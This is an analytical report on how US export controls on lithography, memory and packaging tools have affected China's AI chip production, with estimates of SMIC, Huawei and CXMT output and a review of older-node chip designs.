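Transistor density is a better guide to SMIC's progress than process names. The first three figures below are from Ahmad and Wagner, and the last is from a 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, on Huawei's chip plans.

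| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | an older process that uses some EUV |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | SMIC's best process in production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | a projection, about equal to TSMC's 5 nm process |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips |

By this measure SMIC has a good 6 nm process. McGuire was right when he told Congress in November 2025 that China still could not make 5 nm chips without EUV, and the June 2026 teardown did not change that. The next step, N+4, will be harder than the last because SMIC would probably have to extend quadruple patterning to at least one more layer of wiring. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip on that process in late 2028, by which time TSMC plans to be making chips at 1.6 nm. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

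Density also doesn't measure how much power a chip uses. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt to the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process.

The best-known cost figures are that SMIC's 5 nm process is 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. Fedasiuk and Torres repeat them from a news report of March 2025, months before N+3 appeared in a phone, so they are better read as a forecast than as a measurement. It is also unclear whether the extra cost is per wafer or per working chip. If a wafer costs 40–50% more, and yields are 20% at SMIC and, say, 60% at TSMC, then a working chip from SMIC costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC. An ordinary foundry could not sell chips on those terms,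 but SMIC can because its Chinese customers have few alternatives and the state wants the chips.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. Controls that target SMIC by name will matter less as other chipmakers learn to use these processes.

### How many chips the scanners could print

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that China already has enough immersion machines to make AI chips in very large numbers. They start from the roughly 90 machines China bought in 2024, most of which can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine running nonstop would make 275 × 24 × 365 = 2.4 million exposures a year, and 90 machines would make 217 million.

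The number of wafers this allows depends on how many immersion exposures each one needs. If only the dozen critical layers use immersion machines, with three or so exposures each, a wafer needs about 40. If all 80 steps use them and the critical layers take four exposures each, it needs 116, with 48 for the critical layers and 68 for the other steps. The 90 machines could then process 5.4 million wafers a year at 40 exposures, 2.7 million at 80 and 1.9 million at 116. Fedasiuk and Torres arrive at "several million". Machines stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, so it is safer to halve these figures, to about 0.9 to 2.7 million.

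Huawei needs far fewer. Its target for 2026, as Fedasiuk and Torres report it, is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Each of its AI chips, sold under the name Ascend, contains two. The number of whole dies of area A that fit on a wafer of radius r is approximately

N = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

where the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies without one is e^(−AD). Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%, which implies D = 0.0026 defects per mm². SMIC's real defect rate is not public, but applying this one to Huawei's two recent die sizes gives a sense of scale.

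| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14.2 | 50.5 |
| Wafers for 1.6 million working dies | 113,000 | 32,000 |

Higher yield may be why Huawei made the dies of the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, smaller. In the table, a wafer of small dies yields about twice as much working silicon as a wafer of large ones.

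At 80 exposures a wafer and half speed, two or three immersion machines could print all the Ascend 950 dies Huawei wants. Even with the larger die and 116 exposures a wafer, eleven machines would be enough. If the yield on the larger die fell to 5%, Huawei would need 400,000 wafers, still less than half the most cautious estimate of what the 90 machines could process. Those 90 are only one year's purchases. China has several hundred DUV machines in total, though not all of them use immersion.

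Scanners would start to matter if China tried to match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s in computing power. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so Huawei would need about 46 million of them. On the same assumptions about yield, making them would take 1.8 million wafers a year and about 120 immersion scanners used for nothing else.

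### What holds output down

The calculation supports Fedasiuk and Torres's view of what the scanners can do, but it weakens the inference that stopping further sales would soon reduce the number of AI chips. If a few scanners are enough to meet Huawei's present target, something other than a shortage of scanners must be keeping output low.

Part of the answer is that most of the machines are making other chips. Immersion scanners also print 28 nm chips, and China's factories have plenty of orders for those. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its co-chief executive attributed the strong third quarter to demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Such chips go into AI data centres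 too, but they are not AI accelerators. Phone processors also take up capacity on SMIC's best lines. On the assumptions above, 30 million phone processors would need about 93,000 wafers, roughly three times as many as 1.6 million Ascend 950 dies would need.

SMIC's advanced lines are also small. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Since scanners are relatively plentiful, the shortage is probably in other equipment. The United States forbids the sale of any American tool, even an old model, to China's advanced fabs, and multi-patterning adds to the etching, deposition and measurement they must do. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists high-end measuring tools and lithography among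 China's remaining gaps. McGuire says that SMIC South, which has the country's largest 7 nm line, has kept expanding and improving its yield with help from Dutch and Japanese tools and engineers.

Finally, a finished AI chip needs memory, and Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026.

### Estimates of Chinese output

Like IAPS, Fedasiuk and Torres give a figure of 1–2% for China, but they compare China's capacity with that of the whole "US-led chip ecosystem", while IAPS compares China's production of AI chips with that of US companies. Newer estimates differ greatly depending on what is counted.

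*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the Epoch AI report, estimates Huawei's total computing power for the year at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The full report estimates Huawei's production at 1.5 million Ascend chips, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power equals only 880,000 H100s, or just under 4% of Nvidia's output. At the extremes of the report's uncertainty range, the share is at most 6%.

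Even that overstates what China can make without EUV. About 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 910Cs with foreign memory, much of it from a stockpile, and Huawei got many of the 910C dies from TSMC through an intermediary. The other 1.07 million or so are Ascend 950s, most of them probably with SMIC dies. These are equivalent to about 540,000 H100s, or 2.3% of Nvidia's output. A full comparison would also include other Chinese designers and other American ones, such as Google. The estimate of 1–2% is therefore about right for chips with Chinese-made logic, somewhat low for all the AI chips that Chinese companies will sell in 2026, and wrong as a share of the number of chips.

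The stockpiles also affect comparisons between years. Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, most of them with TSMC-made dies. Epoch AI expects the foreign parts to run out in 2026, so output from 2027 onwards will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This implies that Huawei's production before the increase is under 0.5% of Nvidia's projected 2027 output.

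### Checking the estimates against a data centre

Estimates of chip production rely on guesses about yields, stockpiles and smuggling. Satellite images of data centres provide a partial check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI sites in China. They counted and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They identified which buildings were running by looking for fans that had visibly moved between the colour bands of an image.

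Horinger had an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). This is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

The check is only partly independent, because the photographs show how much power a building can use but not which chips are in it, and Cottier and Bye assumed the racks held chips in line with Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales. Still, a large error in those estimates might have caused a mismatch between chips and buildings, and there was none. Horinger would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the country's biggest sites. All 907,000 of those 910Cs together would provide only about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

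Horinger is growing too slowly to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, after a new building opens with Ascend 950s.

Chinese demand for the chips is strong, so low output is a sign of limited supply rather than of customers preferring Nvidia. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with faster memory, at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has also postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

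### What withholding EUV has achieved

Withholding EUV machines made China's advanced chips more expensive and helped limit their number, but it did not stop China from making them. The clearest effect is that SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's N3P, which Huawei has to make up for with more silicon and larger systems. Huawei links 384 Ascend chips into one system, whereas Nvidia links 72. Weaker chips are relatively well suited to AI because developers can divide the work among many of them, though this takes more power and requires moving more data between chips.

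The lack of EUV explains less of the shortfall in volume. A fab can manage without EUV at 7 nm, and SMIC's immersion machines could print many times more AI dies than Huawei is asking for. The lack of EUV should matter more at each new process, as more layers need quadruple patterning. The hedge argument's premise about shared tools therefore holds for scanners as a class but not for the best scanner. Withholding only the best machine slows a determined buyer. To limit how much the buyer can make, a government also needs controls on the next-best machines and the tools used with them.

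How much those broader controls matter depends partly on how many advanced chips China can buy from abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply in a year until 2028 or 2029. If chip controls are strictly enforced, China's computing power depends mainly on its own factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that under such enforcement the United States would have 17 times as much AI computing power as China in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 times as much if it grows quickly.

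## When the bottleneck moved to memory

The memory shortage that limits Huawei's output is also the best available test of the hedge argument. When the United States introduced its broad controls in October 2022, officials were mainly concerned with AI processors and the machines that make them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), says that memory had become the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips by September 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* adds that Beijing was using trade talks to ask for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than for lithography tools or access to TSMC. Because the critical chip changed while the controls were in force, the shortage can show how much the tool rules covered before anyone amended them.

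The shift to memory is a fairly easy test of whether controls on chipmaking tools can hedge against changes in AI hardware. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) went on sale in 2015, so officials could have seen its importance in 2022. The United States also caused much of China's shortage by banning HBM sales to China in December 2024. A kind of hardware that nobody had seen before would be harder for the controls to cover.

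### Why processors wait for memory

A language model writes its answers in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. To produce a token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, from memory. For a single user, the time this takes is at least

time per token = size of the weights / memory bandwidth

where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. One stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, delivers about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). A chip with eight stacks, the most that Nvidia's Blackwell processors carry, gets 9.6 terabytes a second. It needs 70 / 9,600 = 0.0073 seconds per token, so it can produce about 137 tokens a second.

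The arithmetic takes far less time than fetching the data. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 140 billion operations per token. A processor that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second finishes them in 0.14 milliseconds and then waits about 7 milliseconds for data. Doubling the processor's speed would therefore barely increase output, but output would fall by half if the memory were half as fast.

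Companies that run models reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that the processor reads the weights once for the whole group. In this example, a group of about 50 would keep the processor busy. But it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, so fast memory still matters, especially when conversations are long. Training depends less on bandwidth because it processes a lot of text at once. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

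### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It is fast mainly because it has so many connections. An HBM3E stack sends data over 1,024 lines at once, each carrying at least 9.2 billion bits a second, and 1,024 × 9.2 / 8 gives 1,178 gigabytes a second. Manufacturers make it in roughly this way:

1. A memory fab builds DRAM dies on a wafer. Each memory cell has a transistor and a capacitor, a tall, narrow structure that stores one bit as an electric charge.
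2. An etch tool cuts thousands of deep holes into the silicon. The fab lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs).
3. Workers attach the wafer to a carrier and grind down its back. A "reveal etch" then removes the last of the silicon over the ends of the vias.
4. The plant tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and stacks eight or more working dies on a base die, which handles the traffic to and from the processor.
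5. A bonding machine joins the layers, usually with heat and pressure, and the plant fills the gaps with resin.

The first step uses the same families of tools as a processor fab, although some models are specific to DRAM. The capacitor, for example, requires holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. EUV lithography matters less here than for processors. CSIS notes that Micron, the leading American memory maker, stayed competitive in most kinds of memory although it did not plan to start using EUV until 2025. The vias also need etch and deposition tools, in versions suited to much deeper holes. Grinders and bonders are packaging tools, which a fab doesn't need to make a processor's transistors.

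The premise that future chips will need the same tools therefore holds well for memory dies but less well for stacking them. Withholding EUV, the most effective tool control so far, also hinders memory makers less than processor makers.

### What the 2022 rule caught and missed

US controls covered memory from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted supplies to Chinese fabs that made advanced memory or advanced processors. The memory thresholds were a half-pitch (half the line spacing) of 18 nm or less for DRAM and 128 layers or more for NAND, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. Rhodium Group's *Summary of Tech Controls* shows that the end-use controls and the limits on help from Americans also applied to these memory fabs. A Chinese fab that wanted to make HBM from 18 nm DRAM therefore already needed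 licences for its American tools, even though the rule did not mention HBM.

But Chinese companies could buy HBM instead of making it. The controls of 2022 and 2023 put no countrywide limit on memory sales, and Huawei fitted its Ascend 910B with HBM2E from Samsung. Half-pitch was also a poor measure of memory density, because a fab could fit much more memory into the same area by using more compact cells or stacking the dies, without making its lines any finer. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged both problems in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), which closed much of the gap.

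| What a Chinese company might want | October 2022 rule | December 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| HBM from abroad | no countrywide limit | ban on HBM2E and later; older HBM2 under strict conditions |
| A foreign AI chip with HBM attached | limits on the processor only | no change |
| American tools for a DRAM fab | licence if half-pitch is 18 nm or less | licence if cells are small enough or memory dense enough, which includes HBM |
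| Etch tools for vias | no rule specific to vias | countrywide control on the advanced kind |
| Bonders and grinders | not among the main targets | no countrywide control added |

The new definition of advanced DRAM covers memory with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack, BIS divides the capacity of all the layers by the area the stack occupies. A stack of eight 24-gigabit dies on an area of about 120 mm² therefore has 1.6 gigabits per mm², far above the limit, although each die alone has 0.2 and would fall below it.

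The rule requires a licence to sell HBM itself if its bandwidth per area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per mm². The same stack, at 1,200 gigabytes a second, reaches 10. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. An exception lets sellers ship HBM below 3.3 without a licence if it goes straight to the packaging plant and doesn't end up in a restricted AI chip. In practice this lets HBM2 through, as officials told CSIS they intended. CSIS gives 3.3 as the rule's threshold, but it is the ceiling for this exception.

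The memory rule does not apply to HBM already attached to a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contains HBM3, to China, while Huawei could not legally buy HBM3 for its own chips.

BIS also expanded its countrywide list to include equipment for the reveal etch and etchers that cut vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute. The list now also includes deposition tools for holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. BIS associates these tools with 3D DRAM, which memory makers were still developing, so this was the one case in which officials acted before the hardware changed. BIS put the etch tools for today's DRAM capacitors on a narrower list, which applies mainly to advanced fabs and certain named companies, because older fabs use them too.

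### Two years to stock up

Chinese companies used the twenty-six months between the two rules to prepare. CSIS reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested controlling it. Reuters reported in late July that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese firms were stockpiling it on a large scale.

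BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance with the HBM controls until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in The Decoder. China's whole stockpile came to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, although Epoch AI's later estimates show Huawei still using foreign memory in 2026.

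BIS left CXMT off the Entity List as well. CSIS attributes this to the company's value as a customer and mentions an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued strongly against listing it. CXMT's capacity had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* interprets the omission as a bet that the new countrywide limits, especially those on tools for etching deep holes, would be enough to hold CXMT back.

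### CXMT and YMTC in late 2026

When the rule came out, no Chinese company could make HBM2E, according to Rhodium Group, though CXMT was rumoured to be producing the older HBM2 in volume. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* put CXMT three DRAM generations behind the leaders in 2025, with a process good enough to make HBM up to HBM3. To go beyond HBM3, CXMT would have to shrink its memory cells, which requires more advanced tools.

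CXMT has since moved to HBM3E, at least in name. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making small quantities by August 2026. In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that the company would go ahead although as little as 20% of its output was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds from the Reuters story that CXMT's yields were 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, roughly as ChinaTalk's analysis would predict.

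If the wafers cost the same, CXMT spends 2.3 to 3.5 times as much on them per working stack as SK Hynix. HardverFokusz.hu reports yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to 21%. If those figures are right, CXMT loses far more in making memory dies than in stacking them. That would be consistent with the restrictions on DRAM tools having some effect, but a new process often starts with low yields even in a fab that can buy any machine.

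Forecasts of when CXMT will reach mass production vary. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says it could come in 2027, and HardverFokusz.hu expects it at the end of 2026. 박 (2026), in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*, a July article on a South Korean news site, relays a forecast that mass production of even HBM3 and HBM3E will be difficult within two or three years. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as mass production, so CXMT can ship limited quantities this winter without contradicting the more sceptical forecast.

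Estimates of Chinese HBM output for 2026 differ by a factor of more than two. SemiAnalysis projected 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* projected about 7 million "dies" from Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. The second chip figure follows only if "dies" means whole stacks: 7 million × 70% yield / 8 stacks per chip = 612,500. The 70% is also an assumption, and it matches SK Hynix's yield rather than CXMT's. At a yield of 20–30%, the same 7 million would be enough for only 175,000 to 260,000 chips, close to the SemiAnalysis figure.

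Both forecasts are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year. Perhaps the newer chips need fewer stacks, Chinese output is higher than expected, or more foreign memory is getting in. Popa mentions unofficial channels where HBM costs several times the normal price. In any case, memory is scarce, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose. Epoch AI does not expect growth in Chinese manufacturing to let Huawei catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

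CXMT remains dependent on foreign equipment. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) describes the company trying to expand despite restrictions on importing critical machines. CXMT still has the tools it bought earlier.

YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, is involved in HBM mainly through its subsidiary XMC, which CSIS describes as Huawei's main partner for making it. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 and added XMC two years later, under a designation that also restricts many foreign-made tools. But BIS created an exception that lets XMC buy equipment for older kinds of chip. Sellers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm each year that the machines are not making advanced chips. CSIS thinks the exception could still help China produce HBM. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic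 chipmaking tools* that YMTC aims to use 70% Chinese tools but still needs foreign ones for advanced NAND.

### How much the shared tools helped

The tool rules gave the United States some protection before officials turned to HBM. When Washington banned HBM sales, China had no domestic supplier of the generation Huawei was using, so the ban was bound to hurt once the stockpile ran down. It is unclear how much the 2022 rule contributed to this lack of a supplier, because CXMT was already well behind the leaders. The rule also left CXMT free to buy large numbers of machines for ordinary DRAM, and making that DRAM gives its engineers experience they can apply to HBM.

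The hedge argument usually leaves out that American tools also let the United States restrict memory made abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, together had 83% of the HBM market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. They make their memory with American equipment, which brings it under the foreign direct product rule and allowed the United States to restrict their sales to China. The rule could cover any chip made with those tools, so officials could extend it to memory without first negotiating a ban with South Korea.

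Officials still had to recognise that memory mattered, find a measure that captured it, and decide which machines to add. By then, CXMT had been buying HBM equipment for ten months. The hedge made the problem smaller, but officials had to keep rewriting the rules. BIS amended this one again in January 2025, only six weeks after issuing it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The next generation of HBM, HBM4, may make the tool rules somewhat more useful. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes a shift to custom base dies in HBM4, and SK Hynix has been working with TSMC on it. If the base die becomes a more sophisticated processor, the best HBM will require an advanced logic fab as well as a memory fab.

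The controls are still weakest on packaging. Besides the two kinds of etch tool, BIS added a control on software for designing packages that contain several chips. It also extended its restrictions on supplying Chinese toolmakers to cover packaging equipment as well as chipmaking equipment. But it reviews some license applications for via etchers case by case, and it did not add bonders or grinders to the countrywide list. American companies lead the market for these tools, so Washington could probably do more without waiting for its allies. The same machines could also help a company stack memory on processors from older nodes.

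## Chip designs that might not need the controlled tools

When memory became the scarce part of an AI system, the scarce chips were still made in much the same kind of factory as before. An AI chip that worked well on an old process node would be a harder case for the hedge argument, because China and many other countries already have the machines for old nodes. Engineers have proposed several designs that might work well on them.

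How old a node must be to avoid the controls depends on the rule. The ban on EUV machines doesn't affect 14 nm chips, because making them doesn't require EUV. But the US controls treat logic chips at 16/14 nm and below as advanced, and Chinese fabs that make them have faced restrictions on American tools since 2022. A fab that makes only 28 nm or 40 nm chips can still buy most of what it needs.

### Digital chips moved to newer nodes

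The best-established alternatives to GPUs are other digital chips. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, was a 28 nm chip with a grid of 256 × 256 small calculators. Each one held a weight, multiplied it by a number arriving from one neighbour, added the result to a running total and passed the total to another neighbour. With each calculator doing one multiplication and one addition per step, at 700 million steps a second, the grid performed about 92 trillion operations a second within a power limit of 75 watts. The chip could only run models that were already trained. The next two generations, at 16 nm, could also train them. Google moved to 7 nm for the fourth generation, and the company trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

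The American company Cerebras uses a whole wafer as a single processor, with spare cores to replace defective ones. This keeps data on the silicon, where it travels much faster than between separate chips. Cerebras began with a 16 nm process in 2019, then moved to 7 nm and 5 nm. Its 5 nm wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs two wafers.

Groq, another American company, designed a chip that runs models without HBM. It keeps the weights in SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of room, and each of Groq's first chips holds only 0.23 gigabytes. The same 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them (70 / 0.23). Groq had its first chips made at 14 nm and chose a 4 nm process for the next generation.

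All three companies ended up at nodes that require EUV or extensive multi-patterning, which supports the hedge argument up to a point. They could order from any foundry, so their choices show only that newer nodes make better chips for the money. A company that cannot order from those foundries might still find an older node good enough. Groq's first chip weakens the argument because it was made at 14 nm, and SMIC has had a 14 nm process since 2019. SRAM has also nearly stopped shrinking. TSMC's basic SRAM cell went from about 0.07 square micrometres at 16 nm to 0.021 at 5 nm, and it is still 0.021 in one of the main 3 nm processes. A design that is mostly SRAM therefore loses less by staying on an older node than a GPU does.

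### Older processors bonded to memory

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, has made the best-known Chinese proposal for relying on older nodes. In a November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei argued that 14 nm processors joined to 18 nm DRAM could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips, and that a very large computer built this way would use 85% less energy than a conventional one and cost 57% as much. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wei described the supply chain as entirely Chinese.

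The idea depends on hybrid bonding, which presses two polished wafers together so that tiny copper pads on their faces fuse without solder. Pads 10 micrometres apart allow 10,000 connections per mm², or 4 million on a 400 mm² chip, the size of Huawei's Ascend 950 die. If one in ten carries data, each at a modest billion bits a second, the processor receives 50 terabytes a second, about five times as much as from eight stacks of HBM3E.

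The design gives up capacity to get this speed. At 0.2 gigabits per mm², roughly the density of a current HBM die, one layer of DRAM over the same chip holds 10 gigabytes, whereas eight HBM3E stacks can hold 192. The design also leaves the processor as weak as before. A 14 nm process fits around 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, less than a quarter as many as a 5 nm process. The trade could be worthwhile when a chip answers one user at a time and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the older transistors would be a serious handicap there. Tom's Hardware calls the design hypothetical and finds no evidence that it exists, and Wei's speech includes no test results.

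The design would not escape the controls on tools either, because its 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM are exactly at the thresholds of the October 2022 rule. It appeals to China because the country already has machines that can make both parts. China also has experience with the extra step of bonding the wafers, since YMTC has bonded wafers this way in its storage chips for years.

Huawei wants to use the same bonding to stack logic on logic. Its LogicFolding method splits a single block of circuitry across two wafers, so signals travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes this as much harder than AMD's stacking of cache memory on a processor. According to Caixin Global (2026), Huawei says its 2026 phone processor has 238 million transistors per mm² and that the company will reach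 the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 without EUV.

Futurum Group's *Does Huawei's Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* puts the density gain from folding at 55%, which implies 154 million transistors per mm² before folding. Ahmad and Wagner measured only 113 million in SMIC's best process, so Huawei is either using a newer process or counting differently. More importantly, a folded chip has two layers of silicon under each square millimetre. If those two layers hold 1.55 times as many transistors as one did, each wafer provides about a quarter fewer of them. That is tolerable in a phone, where space is short, but SMIC's advanced lines process too few wafers for Huawei's AI chips.

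TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) raises two other doubts, about heat and about whether Huawei has the design software. Heat is a particular problem for AI accelerators, which run at full power for weeks. Futurum Group expects the full design to reach data-centre chips only around 2030.

### Computing inside the memory

Analogue in-memory computing departs further from the GPU. It represents numbers as physical quantities, such as currents, and does the arithmetic in the place where the weights are stored. One version uses resistive memory, whose cells can be set to let more or less current through. A grid of such cells holds a matrix of weights, with each weight stored as a conductance G. Applying a voltage V to each row sends a current of G × V through each cell, and the wire at the foot of each column adds the currents up:

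I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i

A grid of memory cells can do matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in a neural network, in one step. The weights stay in the grid, so the chip doesn't have to wait for them to arrive from memory. The weakness is precision, because the values stored in the cells drift, the wires have resistance, and the currents are never exactly what they should be.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, attacked that weakness at Peking University, with chips from a commercial 40 nm process. They worked on a related problem, solving the equation Ax = b for x, and each of their cells stored one of eight levels, or 3 bits. Their method refines a rough answer:

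1. A small array with its outputs wired back to its inputs settles on an approximate x. In one test the average error was 19%, which is only about 2.4 bits of precision.
2. A larger chip multiplies A by that x to find how far the result is from b. To do so accurately, it splits each number into 3-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces separately and combines the results digitally.
3. The remaining error goes back into the small array, which produces a correction.
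4. The cycle repeats, and each round adds about 3 bits.

After ten rounds, the system had inverted a 16 × 16 matrix to 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit digital arithmetic. It then separated the signals of eight phones reaching a base station with 128 antennas, and after three rounds it made no more errors than a digital processor. These results are an impressive answer to the old complaint that analogue computing is imprecise.

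The result became famous because Peking University (2025) reported that, with future improvements, the device could be 1,000 times as fast as top digital processors such as the H100. But Zuo and colleagues compared it with one core of an H100, and the full chip has 16,896, so 1,000 times the speed of one core is about 6% of the speed of an H100. An analogue chip could also hold many solvers, so a fair test would compare equal areas of silicon. The converters between analogue and digital signals would put the analogue chip at a disadvantage in that test, because they take up most of the solver's area. The factor of 1,000 also assumes bigger arrays and faster amplifiers than the team had. Using the response times they measured, they project about 10 times the speed of one core on a 128 × 128 problem, with 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency.

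None of this involved an AI model. Some training methods solve equations of this kind, but running a language model is mostly plain multiplication, on a far larger scale than in the experiment. At three cells per weight, a model of 70 billion weights would fill about 200,000 of the team's larger chips, which have about a million cells each. Commercial chips would hold far more cells each, but the model would still need the same total number, all working accurately.

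This technology is best suited to running a finished model, because the weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights constantly, and every change means rewriting cells that never take exactly the intended value. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI accelerators, says this makes training on such hardware more difficult. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* finds that errors in writing the cells can ruin the output of generative models even after training, because the errors build up from one step of the calculation to the next.

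Analogue chips can make up for an old node to a surprising extent, though. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a 14 nm prototype called HERMES-Core that performs 1.59 trillion operations a second per mm². An H100, made on a 4 nm-class process, performs about 2.4 trillion at 8 bits. The comparison favours the prototype, because its figure covers a single core while the H100's covers the entire chip, including supporting circuits. Still, an ordinary digital design at 14 nm would be much further behind the H100.

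### Computing with light

A photonic chip encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of laser light. One common component, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. If the delay shifts the phase by φ, a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves through one exit. At 120 degrees that fraction is 0.25, so a beam of brightness 0.8 leaves with brightness 0.2, and the device has multiplied 0.8 by 0.25. A detector that collects several beams adds their values.

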